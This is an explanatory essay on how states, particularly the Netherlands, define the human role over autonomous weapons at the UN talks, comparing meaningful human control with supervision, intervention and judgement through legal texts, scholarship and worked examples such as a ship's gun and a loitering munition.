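# Meaningful Human Control, Supervision or Intervention: How States Describe the Human Role in Autonomous Weapons

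## What are states disagreeing about?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They agree that humans must remain responsible for the use of force and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. They disagree about what to call the role humans must play and how much it requires. The Netherlands has long argued for "meaningful human control". Other governments speak of human supervision, the ability to intervene, or human judgement, and a few object to the word "control".

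### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Some of these weapons are decades old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on U.S. Navy ships, defends against missiles and aircraft that have got past all other defences. Once the crew sets it to automatic, it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. The crew decides to let the gun fire, for as long as it is on, at anything that approaches the ship as an attacking missile or aircraft would, but does not choose the individual targets.

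All autonomous weapons share the same basic mechanism, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of object such as a military vehicle. The user therefore knows what kind of object the weapon should hit, but not which one, or exactly when or where. This does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine triggered by a footstep works the same way, and the ICRC classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. As early as 1907, states agreed on rules for sea mines that explode on contact.

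The definition also covers some newer drones. A loitering munition is a flying warhead that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it. With some models, a person picks the target on a screen. Others can find and strike a radar station by themselves, and those are autonomous weapons because, as with the Phalanx, nobody has to do anything between activation and strike.

A human role that seems sufficient for a ship's gun may seem insufficient for a drone, because the two are used in different settings. According to the ICRC, armed forces have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can break off the attack. A loitering munition searches for its target, possibly over land where people live. The ICRC fears that such offensive weapons, together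 with swarms and a widening range of targets, will erode the earlier limits on use.

The definition excludes much military technology, including drones that are autonomous only in navigation, missiles that lock on to a target someone has already chosen, and software that helps staff officers decide what to attack.

States disagree about which characteristics define an autonomous weapon. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter on the 2019 talks for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that India wanted to treat the capacity to learn, or to redefine a mission, as a key characteristic. Costa Rica and Peru found that too restrictive. Russia denied that autonomy was a key characteristic, since many existing weapons have it. The Netherlands has used a definition under which humans can no longer stop the attack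 after launch. Many delegations concluded that they would make more progress by discussing what humans must do than by describing the machine.

### Where a person can act

An attack begins long before anyone fires. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe NATO's targeting cycle, the six-phase procedure that runs from a political aim to a strike and its aftermath. If NATO wants to disable an enemy's air defences, for example, its political council first decides that it must intervene, sets the objectives and approves broad sets of targets.

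In phase one the commander turns those aims into military tasks. In phase two, staff officers work out which radars, launchers and command posts the enemy's system depends on, check the intelligence on each, ask whether attacking it would be lawful and useful, and rank those that remain. The commander approves the resulting list. This work can take many months. In phase three, specialists match each target with a suitable weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. They might, for example, propose a loitering munition for a radar that keeps moving. In phase four the commander gives final approval and assigns each target to a unit. In phase five that unit plans its mission in detail, then finds the target, fixes its position, tracks it and attacks. The weapon's activation and the strike both happen in this phase. In phase six, staff assess what the attack achieved and whether it was lawful,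 and the results feed back into phase one. In practice the phases overlap, and officers return to earlier ones as information changes.

Activation is the dividing line in the debate about autonomy. Before activation, people can choose the weapon and the type of target, limit the area and duration of the attack, keep civilians away, or decide not to attack. Between activation and the strike, they can monitor the weapon and, if it has a working communications link and there is time, approve, redirect or cancel the attack. After the strike, they can investigate, hold someone responsible and change how they use the weapon. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes three kinds of control in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022): control over the weapon's parameters, over the environment of use, and through human–machine interaction during use. People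 exercise the first two largely before activation and the third after it.

The cycle also shows that the phrase "selects targets" is ambiguous. In the example, officers selected enemy radars as targets in phase two, and the munition selects one particular radar in phase five. Ekelhof argues that the debate has focused too much on the weapon and too little on the process around it. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) later presented a framework of human decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels and how they influence one another. A government that counts all of these decisions will find a good deal of human involvement in an attack, even when a government that counts only the last few minutes finds none.

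None of this fits the Phalanx very well. Ekelhof points out that forces acting in self-defence do not go through an elaborate targeting process, and NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, likewise does not limit self-defence. For a ship's gun, the human role consists mainly of designing the system, setting the standing orders, deciding to switch it on, and keeping watch afterwards.

Soldiers and diplomats often reduce the human role to a person's position relative to a "loop", the sequence of finding, choosing and striking a target. A human is in the loop when the weapon cannot strike until that person approves the attack. A human is on the loop when the weapon can strike by itself while that person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene after activation. Under the definition above, a weapon that waits for approval of every strike is not operating autonomously.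 The loop terms also leave out everything people decided in the first four phases.

### The rules of war and whom they bind

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has three main rules for attacks. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objects, not civilians, civilian property, or soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if they find that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

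These duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of this law, assigns some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC accepts that a machine can carry out technical tasks, but says a human must determine whether the attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision.

Autonomy makes that harder because the human must decide earlier. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. A gunner who sees the vehicle can judge it on the spot, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance, for everything that might match the target profile anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this without strict limits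 on targets, place and duration. Russia and the United States argued in the 2019 talks that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law, for instance by making force more precise. Neither view settles how closely a person must follow the weapon after activation, and the three rules do not mention autonomous weapons.

### The Convention and its eleven principles

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others support. After three rounds of informal meetings, the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met formally since 2017. Every member state may take part, and international organisations and campaign groups attend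 as well. The group also works by consensus, and it can make recommendations but not law.

In 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles. A year later it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh. The member states endorsed all eleven that November in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). Four of the principles concern law and responsibility. International humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons; humans stay responsible for decisions to use them; states must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control; and states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. Most of the others are practical or cautionary. Developers should consider safeguards against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and assess risks during design and testing. States should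 consider whether the technology could help forces obey the law, and should not describe the machines as if they were persons or hamper peaceful uses. Another principle is that the Convention is an appropriate place for the discussion.

Principle (c), added in 2019, deals with human–machine interaction. Under it, people may interact with a weapon in different ways and at different points between its design and its use, and this should ensure that any use complies with international law. The quality and extent of the interaction depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The principle sets a goal but leaves the amount of human involvement open, which is probably why everyone could accept it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that states could not agree on what type or degree of control each stage requires. Also in 2019, the United States insisted that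 the group remove "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its report, a decision that Brazil and Costa Rica criticised.

### What hangs on a word

The guiding principles are not legally binding. The expert group has since drafted elements of a possible future instrument, in successive versions known as the rolling text. The November 2024 version, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, included a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". If states adopted this wording as law, the phrase after "without" would determine which weapons were lawful.

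Suppose the loitering munition that hunts for radars has no radio link, so nobody can watch it or call it back after launch. Before launching it, an officer has studied the area, established that no civilians are there, and limited the flight to half an hour. If the treaty requires human judgement, the officer has arguably exercised it. If it requires supervision during the flight, or the ability to intervene, the attack is unlawful however careful the officer was. If it requires control, whether the attack is lawful depends on whether limits set in advance count as control.

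The choice of word also affects who is held responsible for a mistake. If the same munition had a communications link to an operator and hit the radar of a civilian airport, investigators applying a duty to supervise would start with the operator, who watched and did not stop it. They would start instead with the commander, and what the commander could have known at the time, if the duty were to exercise judgement before launch.

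Delegations fight over other words for similar reasons: the Convention's Review Conference in November 2026 settled for a decision to "elaborate" an instrument after Russia refused the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On the human role, most states in the 2019 talks spoke of control and the United States of judgement, while a handful of others, Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom among them, put forward compromise terms that included supervision and intervention. In outline, the four terms mean this:

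- Human control: people have enough knowledge, authority and influence over the weapon's use of force to be answerable for it.
- Human supervision: a person watches the weapon while it operates.
- Human intervention: a person acts on the weapon after activation, for example by approving, changing or stopping an attack.
- Human judgement: a person weighs the facts, the law and the values at stake, before or during an attack.

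## What does each concept require of the human?

The four terms differ on when a human must act, which human must act, and what that person must know and be able to do. Diplomats nevertheless often treat the terms as interchangeable.

### Supervision, intervention and judgement

Supervision requires an operator to know what the weapon is doing and what is around it while it operates. Read literally, the word means nothing more, so an operator who sees a mistake coming but cannot prevent it is still supervising. Most people who use the word mean more than this. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* treats the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off as part of supervisory control. To intervene, the operator needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation, enough time to act, and either a communication link or physical controls. A treaty that said only "supervision"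 would not make clear whether states had to provide all of this.

Intervention also comes after activation, and the person who intervenes may be an operator or a commander with access to the weapon's controls. What counts as intervening varies widely. At a 2018 side event in Geneva, the roboticist Noel Sharkey described four arrangements, which are summarised in Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018): a person may choose the targets, choose from a list that a program suggests, approve a target the program has selected, or have a short time to veto the program's selection. Only the last arrangement lets the weapon strike if the person does nothing. All four give a person the power to affect the attack, but the word "intervention" does not specify what that person must know. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) warn in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*,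 a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, that if people approve the machine's calculation without scrutiny, a weapon that appears to be remote-controlled may in effect be autonomous.

Anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack can exercise judgement, at almost any point. Judgement requires knowledge of the facts and the law, but no power over the weapon once it is in the air. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise judgement before deployment, which leaves room for lethal autonomous weapons. The British organisation Article 36 considers judgement necessary but not sufficient. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes control as the mechanism that carries human judgement into the working of the machine. A commander who realises, an hour after launch, that the target is no longer lawful has exercised judgement,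 but cannot act on it without some form of control.

| Concept | When must the human act? | Which human? | What must that person know? | What must that person be able to do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | While the weapon operates | An operator | What the weapon is doing and what is around it | Watch; stop the weapon only if the rule adds this |
| Intervention | Between activation and strike | An operator or commander with access to the controls | Not specified | Approve, change or stop the attack |
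| Judgement | Before or during the attack | Anyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack | The facts, the law and the likely effects | Decide whether and how to attack |
| Meaningful human control | Before activation, and afterwards if the weapon operates for long | Commanders and operators, supported by designers and others | The aim, the weapon, the target and its surroundings | Limit the attack, start it deliberately, and stop it where necessary |

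The last row simplifies the most, because the supporters of meaningful human control have defined it in several ways.

### How meaningful human control took shape

The phrase began as a criticism of British policy. In 2011 a Ministry of Defence doctrine note observed that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the system assessed the rules of war appropriately. In March 2013, however, a minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out the tension between the two statements. Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. The organisation asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks",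 and gave three requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- Action: a person must do something deliberate to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

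None of the three requires that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack, and a commander must assess each one. An attack may include several targets, but Article 36 argued that control stops being meaningful when a machine carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration. It later worried that armed forces would broaden the definition of "attack" to suit their weapons. If they treated a week of hunting for tanks across a province as a single attack, one decision at the start would cover the whole week. Boulanin and colleagues consider an attack to begin when the weapon is activated, because from then on it endangers everything in its area that fits the target profile. On that reading, the longer the weapon is active, the longer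 the attack lasts and the more the commander must foresee.

In a background paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016) derived meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense. "Meaningful" refers to the threshold of control that such a person does not reach. Article 36 conceded that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" could serve the same purpose, and that each would be just as vague until states specified the control they wanted.

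The 2016 paper also set out four key elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the context. There must be timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. There must also be a framework of accountability that covers the people who produce and maintain the weapon as well as the commander. Intervention was new, and Article 36 wrote that a weapon may need it when it operates for a longer period, because the information behind the decision to launch goes out of date.

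In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security in Washington examined existing uses of weapons: soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft beyond visual range, ships launching missiles, and automatic defensive guns. From what these cases have in common, they identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, designers, testers and trainers have made sure that operators can control the weapon effectively.

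Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that includes Sharkey. That definition requires a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. They replied that nobody has had such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can stop a stone after throwing it. Because almost no weapon in history meets this definition, we cannot use it to identify what is new about autonomy.

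This is a good objection to requiring an abort button on every weapon. It is weaker for a weapon that flies for hours before selecting a target, because a stone lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Article 36's conditional requirement, which ties the need for intervention to how long the weapon operates.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines meaningful human control more narrowly, as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. It then calls it paradoxical to build autonomous weapons only to restrict them in this way. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Swedish defence research report, Eklund treats supervision and the ability to intervene together as only one element among several, alongside control of the context and understanding of the weapon. An argument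 against constant supervision therefore counts against the 2026 definition, but not necessarily against Article 36's.

### Tracking and tracing

None of these lists explains why a particular combination of knowledge and ability should amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They built on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug or a phobia fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act, and turn the two tests into conditions they call tracking and tracing.

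Tracking means that the system responds to both the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Suppose a commander will not attack if children are at the target. The system meets the condition if it would detect children when they were there, would not report them when they were absent, and would hold fire whenever it detected them. It must do this across a wide range of circumstances, not just in the one that occurs. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies got the answers right by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that recognised military lorries by the mud around them would fail in the same way, even if it did well in tests.

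Tracing means that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. A commander meets the condition if they understand a weapon's limits, accept responsibility for using it and launch it.

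Tracing fails, and nobody is in control, when the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers know how limited the weapon is but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience.

The theory allows control at a distance in space and time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also disagree that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies the theory to drone swarms and concludes that control over them must be spread across many people and stages. The Dutch government also describes control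 as distributed. Boulanin and colleagues argue, however, that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures at the point of use that let the user judge the specific attack.

Tracking and tracing ensure that someone is responsible for an attack, but not that the attack is lawful. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the outcome traces back to the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is meaningful human control.

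### What the concept was meant to protect

In its *Statement on Meaningful Human Control, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018), Human Rights Watch called for a requirement of meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks. Bonnie Docherty, who delivered the statement to the expert group, observed that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force, whatever they called it. Human Rights Watch considered "meaningful human control" the strongest wording, but thought the shared recognition that humans must be substantially involved mattered more. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, Harvard's human rights clinic, had named three aims: to protect human dignity, to help forces comply with the law, and to promote accountability. Article 36 and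 the SIPRI study add predictability, on which the other aims partly depend.

Proportionality illustrates the argument from humanitarian law most clearly. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to weigh them, and Human Rights Watch argues that nobody can program a machine in advance for every situation it may face. Experts at a workshop that SIPRI and the ICRC held in June 2019 disagreed about whether this difficulty is permanent. Some thought better technology might overcome it, and that users would need to exercise less control as weapons improved. Others held that the law requires people to make these judgements however good the weapon is.

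Article 36 belongs to the second camp. It holds that a machine runs a process whose results a commander has to anticipate, and that the machine does not itself apply the law. If the first camp is right, the legal case for strict human control weakens as machines improve. Boulanin and colleagues report that, for now, both camps agree that users must control the weapon's settings, its surroundings and their own interaction with it.

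Accountability raises a different problem, because a weapon that normally works lawfully can still malfunction. Horowitz and Scharre describe a weapon that hits a wrong target no human chose. If nobody is responsible, philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes avoiding such gaps as the purpose of meaningful human control. A government could respond by declaring the commander responsible for whatever happens. Human Rights Watch objects that it would be legally difficult, and often unfair, to hold a person responsible for a robot's unforeseeable actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A commander who had none of these might well be acquitted, even if regulations made the commander responsible.

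The argument from moral agency and dignity does not depend on how often machines make mistakes. Human Rights Watch points out that weapons have no compassion or empathy, which restrain people from killing civilians, and that machines cannot appreciate the value of a human life. Letting them decide who dies therefore undermines the dignity of the victims. Article 36 makes the related point that obeying the law has moral value because people could choose to disobey it, and nobody wants to build a weapon that could make that choice.

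The argument from dignity will not convince someone who judges weapons only by their results. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon met every requirement of existing law, and the argument from dignity is one answer. It is strongest for weapons that target people, since it is harder to see how a gun that shoots down missiles offends anyone's dignity. Article 36 (2019) told the expert group that it was uneasy about reducing a person to a pattern of sensor data in order to target them.

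Predictability matters because attackers must be able to foresee their weapons' effects in order to limit them, as the law requires. Boulanin and colleagues explain that even a weapon that follows fixed rules is hard to predict, because the outcome also depends on what it encounters. A weapon that keeps learning after activation is even harder to predict. Article 36 concludes that a larger area or a longer period always means less control in environments of equal complexity, but acknowledges that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land.

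### Watching, stopping and limiting

People can watch a weapon, be able to stop it, or limit it beforehand, and they can do any one of these without the other two. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports a similar division by the Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. Under "boxed autonomy", people confine the weapon to fixed limits. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. Under "supervised autonomy", people monitor the weapon throughout and intervene when necessary.

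Some existing weapons are controlled only through limits set before launch. Article 36 (2014) describes sensor-fused weapons, which search a small area for an object that matches a profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strike the first match. The person who fires chooses the area but has no control after launch. The British anti-tank missile Brimstone also searches for its own targets, although its users can restrict it to searching only after a given point or to accepting targets only inside a set box. If the area is small and the search short, the commander can know fairly well what else is there. The commander also has to know what else fits the profile, which Article 36 warns might include a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a human to monitor each attack until the missile hit, and Brimstone was given more ways for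 a human to oversee the final choice of target.

Suppose a drone films the area while a sensor-fused weapon is searching it, and the crew sees a school bus drive in. The crew is supervising the attack but cannot intervene.

The power to stop an attack is also of little use without information. Horowitz and Scharre imagine a person in a room who must press a button every time a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. If that person had a second button that cancelled the attack, they could intervene but would still not know when to. An operator who sees only a symbol on a radar screen and has seconds to use a veto is not much better off. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the problem.

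### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

In case A, a warship on the open sea sets its gun to fire automatically at incoming missiles. Judgement falls mainly to the commander, who must decide before activation whether the threat justifies automatic fire and whether any civilian or friendly aircraft could match the target profile. Supervision requires an operator at the console who follows what the gun is doing and what is approaching. Intervention requires a way for the crew to switch the gun off, which they can do without a radio link because they are on board. If intervention meant approving every shot, the gun would be useless against missiles that arrive before anyone can respond.

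Meaningful human control combines most of these demands. The crew must understand the gun, keep the target profile narrow, know what is in the area, activate the gun deliberately and switch it off when circumstances change. They can do all this on the open sea. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least thirty countries with supervised defensive systems for ships, vehicles or bases, and noted that these had been in use for decades without much controversy. The gun is acceptable under all four concepts, unless a state insists on human approval for each shot. If the ship sails close to a busy airport, the commander must reconsider using the gun, because the earlier judgement was made for an empty sky.

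In case B, an officer launches a loitering munition to find and destroy a military vehicle in a town. The munition can search for five hours and has no radio link. Under a requirement of judgement, the officer must consider before launch which vehicles might match the profile, who might be near them, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If judgement before launch is legally sufficient, an officer who does this conscientiously has arguably complied, even if by the fourth hour the soldiers have left and a family is using the vehicle.

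Requiring either supervision or intervention rules out the munition, because nobody can watch it or reach it. The officer could set it to destroy itself after five hours, but setting a limit beforehand is neither supervision nor intervention.

Meaningful human control rules it out as well, although its proponents give different reasons. On Article 36's account, a five-hour operation in a town needs the possibility of timely intervention. Horowitz and Scharre do not require that anyone be able to recall a weapon, but they do require enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and it is hard to see how the officer could have that so far in advance. The munition also fails the tracking condition if the officer would spare a vehicle with children beside it and the sensors register only engine heat. For autonomous weapons that states do not prohibit, the ICRC (2022) recommends combining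 limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use, such as keeping the weapons away from civilians, with effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. The munition falls short on nearly all of these measures.

A radio link would let an operator supervise the munition and intervene, but the operator might see too little to know when to stop the attack. Tight limits on where and how long the munition flies may achieve more. Horowitz and Scharre's version of meaningful human control would probably allow the earlier attack on a radar, in which nobody could call the munition back but the officer had limited its flight to half an hour over an area without civilians.

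In 2019, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) gave the expert group another pair of examples, both weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions, while the other also fires back at their source. iPRAW thought that system design and continued supervision after activation could provide meaningful human control over the interceptor. The counterattack also requires someone to understand the situation at the place the fire came from and make a legal judgement before the weapon shoots. No one can do that at activation, because no one yet knows where the enemy will fire from. If the enemy has put a mortar beside an apartment block, an operator watching the incoming shells on radar is supervising the weapon but knows nothing about the people in the building.

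## Why did the Netherlands choose meaningful human control?

The Dutch government wanted to keep the option of using weapons that nobody can stop after launch. A duty to intervene would have ruled out those weapons, and a duty to supervise them would have achieved little. "Meaningful human control", as the Dutch understood it, allowed such weapons because people could exercise that control while planning the attack. The government took this position in 2016. In 2022 it supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, saying the ban's main purpose was to preserve human judgement.

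### A weapon that nobody can stop

In April 2015 the ministers of foreign affairs and defence requested a joint report from two official advisory bodies: the AIV, a council on international affairs, and the CAVV, a committee on public international law. Their joint committee, led by a retired lieutenant general, consulted a programme director of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against these weapons, and Jeroen van den Hoven, who later helped devise the theory of tracking and tracing. Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral student, sat in on the meetings. The government helped fund her research on targeting, which may partly explain why the Dutch have paid so much attention to the planning of attacks.

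In *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015), the AIV and the CAVV defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human decides to deploy it, selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria in an attack that "cannot be stopped by human intervention". The last condition makes this definition narrower than the usual one. It excludes a ship's gun that picks its own targets if the crew can switch it off, although such a gun is usually considered autonomous.

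The advisers reached this definition by sorting weapons according to the human's place in the loop. A person selects the target of a Tomahawk cruise missile, so that person is in the loop. The Goalkeeper, a gun that defends Dutch frigates, finds its own targets, but its operators can shut it down, so they are on the loop. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that searches an area for radars, and the person is out of the loop because nobody can call off the attack. Only weapons like the Harpy fit the definition, and the advisers knew of just a few.

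They thought that such weapons could be lawful. They expected attacks on the high seas, under water, in the air or in sparsely populated areas to generally satisfy the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If that is right, the human role must come mainly before activation. An officer might be able to follow a Harpy on a screen but could not change what it did next. A treaty that required every autonomous weapon to allow human intervention would ban every weapon that meets the Dutch definition.

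The first recommendation in the advisers' report was that autonomous weapons should have a role in the Dutch armed forces, always under meaningful human control. Weapons that need no further instructions can operate where communication is difficult or impossible, and can replace soldiers in dangerous situations.

### Control over the whole targeting process

The advisers distinguished two loops to explain how people can control a weapon they cannot stop. In the narrow loop, the weapon selects and attacks an individual target. The wider loop covers the whole targeting process. Once a Harpy is in the air, people are no longer in the narrow loop, but in the wider loop they have already set the military aim, chosen the type of target and the weapon, and limited the area and duration of the search. In the advisers' view, people still make the decision to use force, but they make it earlier, and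 the weapon decides nothing because it acts on rules that people wrote and on signals from its sensors.

The Dutch used the phrase "meaningful human control" differently from Article 36, which wanted human control over individual attacks. The AIV and the CAVV noted Article 36's position and replied that anyone assessing meaningful human control should look at the targeting process as a whole.

For this to work, the commander must understand before launch how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors, whether its target criteria leave room for false targets, and in what conditions its behaviour becomes uncertain. Uncertainty matters less where there are only military targets than where there are civilians. The advisers adopted the three components of control that Horowitz and Scharre had proposed. They also used Horowitz and Scharre's point about the catapult to argue against requiring that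 a commander always be able to abort an attack.

They also compared meaningful human control with judgement and predictability, and considered both too limited. They argued that controlling a weapon always involves judgement, but that a person can exercise judgement without controlling the weapon. They added that judgement "implies supervision rather than control". They did not elaborate, but they evidently regarded supervision as the weaker idea. By predictability, they meant that a commander can foresee what might happen without knowing precisely what will. They saw this as one aspect of control, not a replacement for it.

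The Netherlands also had a diplomatic reason, since in 2015 it could reasonably believe that meaningful human control was the term states were most likely to agree on. In its request for advice, the government had observed that agreement seemed to be forming around the phrase at the UN talks. The advisers had the same impression and cited Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who had told that year's meeting that meaningful human control was emerging as a guide to which weapons were acceptable.

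In the government's formal response, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) accepted both the definition and the concept. The two ministers agreed that no new rules were needed, because meaningful human control followed from existing law and military practice. They wrote that designers must ensure the weapon gives its users the relevant information clearly and in time, and that testers must try it in realistic conditions. A legal committee at the defence ministry must review the weapon before the Netherlands acquires it. Commanders and operators must receive training, which the ministry already required for its most automated defences. After an attack, people must assess what the weapon did.

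According to the 2015 advice, both the commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon and the operator who switches it on can be called to account, because each makes a decision about its use. The advisers also wanted autonomous weapons to record data so that investigators could work out what had gone wrong.

### What the ministers told parliament

The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) records a written exchange between the lower house and ministers. In it, the liberal party D66 asked whether human intervention must remain possible while an autonomous weapon is in use. The ministers said no. Their definition of an autonomous weapon under meaningful human control assumed that a person could no longer intervene after deployment.

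The Socialist Party asked whether humans must have control when the weapon selects and attacks a target. The ministers again said no. They said weapons that did this by themselves already existed, and that the important thing was for someone to weigh the decision carefully beforehand and for the commander to be able to account for it afterwards. In their view, this critical phase could in principle be autonomous if people had enough control before and after it and the attack complied with international law.

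In 2016, the Dutch government held that meaningful human control could exist where intervention was impossible. It used "supervision" more narrowly, for what the operators of the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, an air defence missile system, do. It is fairly safe to infer from the definition and these answers that the advisers and ministers avoided the other terms because those terms would exclude weapons that operators cannot stop, but neither group said so.

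The Labour Party asked whether "autonomous" did not simply mean "without meaningful human control", which would make an autonomous weapon under such control a contradiction. The government avoided this by distinguishing autonomous weapons, which people control through the wider loop, from "fully autonomous" weapons, which nobody controls and which it rejected outright. But the advisers had described a fully autonomous weapon as one that carries out the whole targeting process, from formulating the military objective to determining the time and place of deployment. On that description, the Dutch requirement excluded a weapon that the advisers thought unlikely to be developed in the next few decades, and they could not see why a state would want to develop it.

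The advisers did identify a more practical limit, which concerns weapons that might one day learn from experience and change their own rules of conduct. If people could no longer predict what such a weapon would do, they would no longer have meaningful human control over it, however carefully they had planned the attack. This limit could exclude even a weapon with quite modest abilities.

### The Goalkeeper and the Patriot

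The Goalkeeper on Dutch frigates and the country's ground-based Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, could already find and attack targets by themselves. In their 2015 request for advice, the ministers said that operators set the level of automation according to the threat. The less time there is to respond, the more the system has to do by itself, while the operators keep monitoring it. The AIV and the CAVV acknowledged that the operators might be too slow to prevent a mistaken attack and only able to shut the system down afterwards. Patriot systems had mistakenly shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

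Dutch governments have been determined to keep both systems. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the ministers of foreign affairs and defence at the time, called them vital to national security and warned against a ban defined so broadly that it would include them. The case for such defences has grown stronger as missiles have become faster, and the ministers noted that a hypersonic missile leaves people too little time to react.

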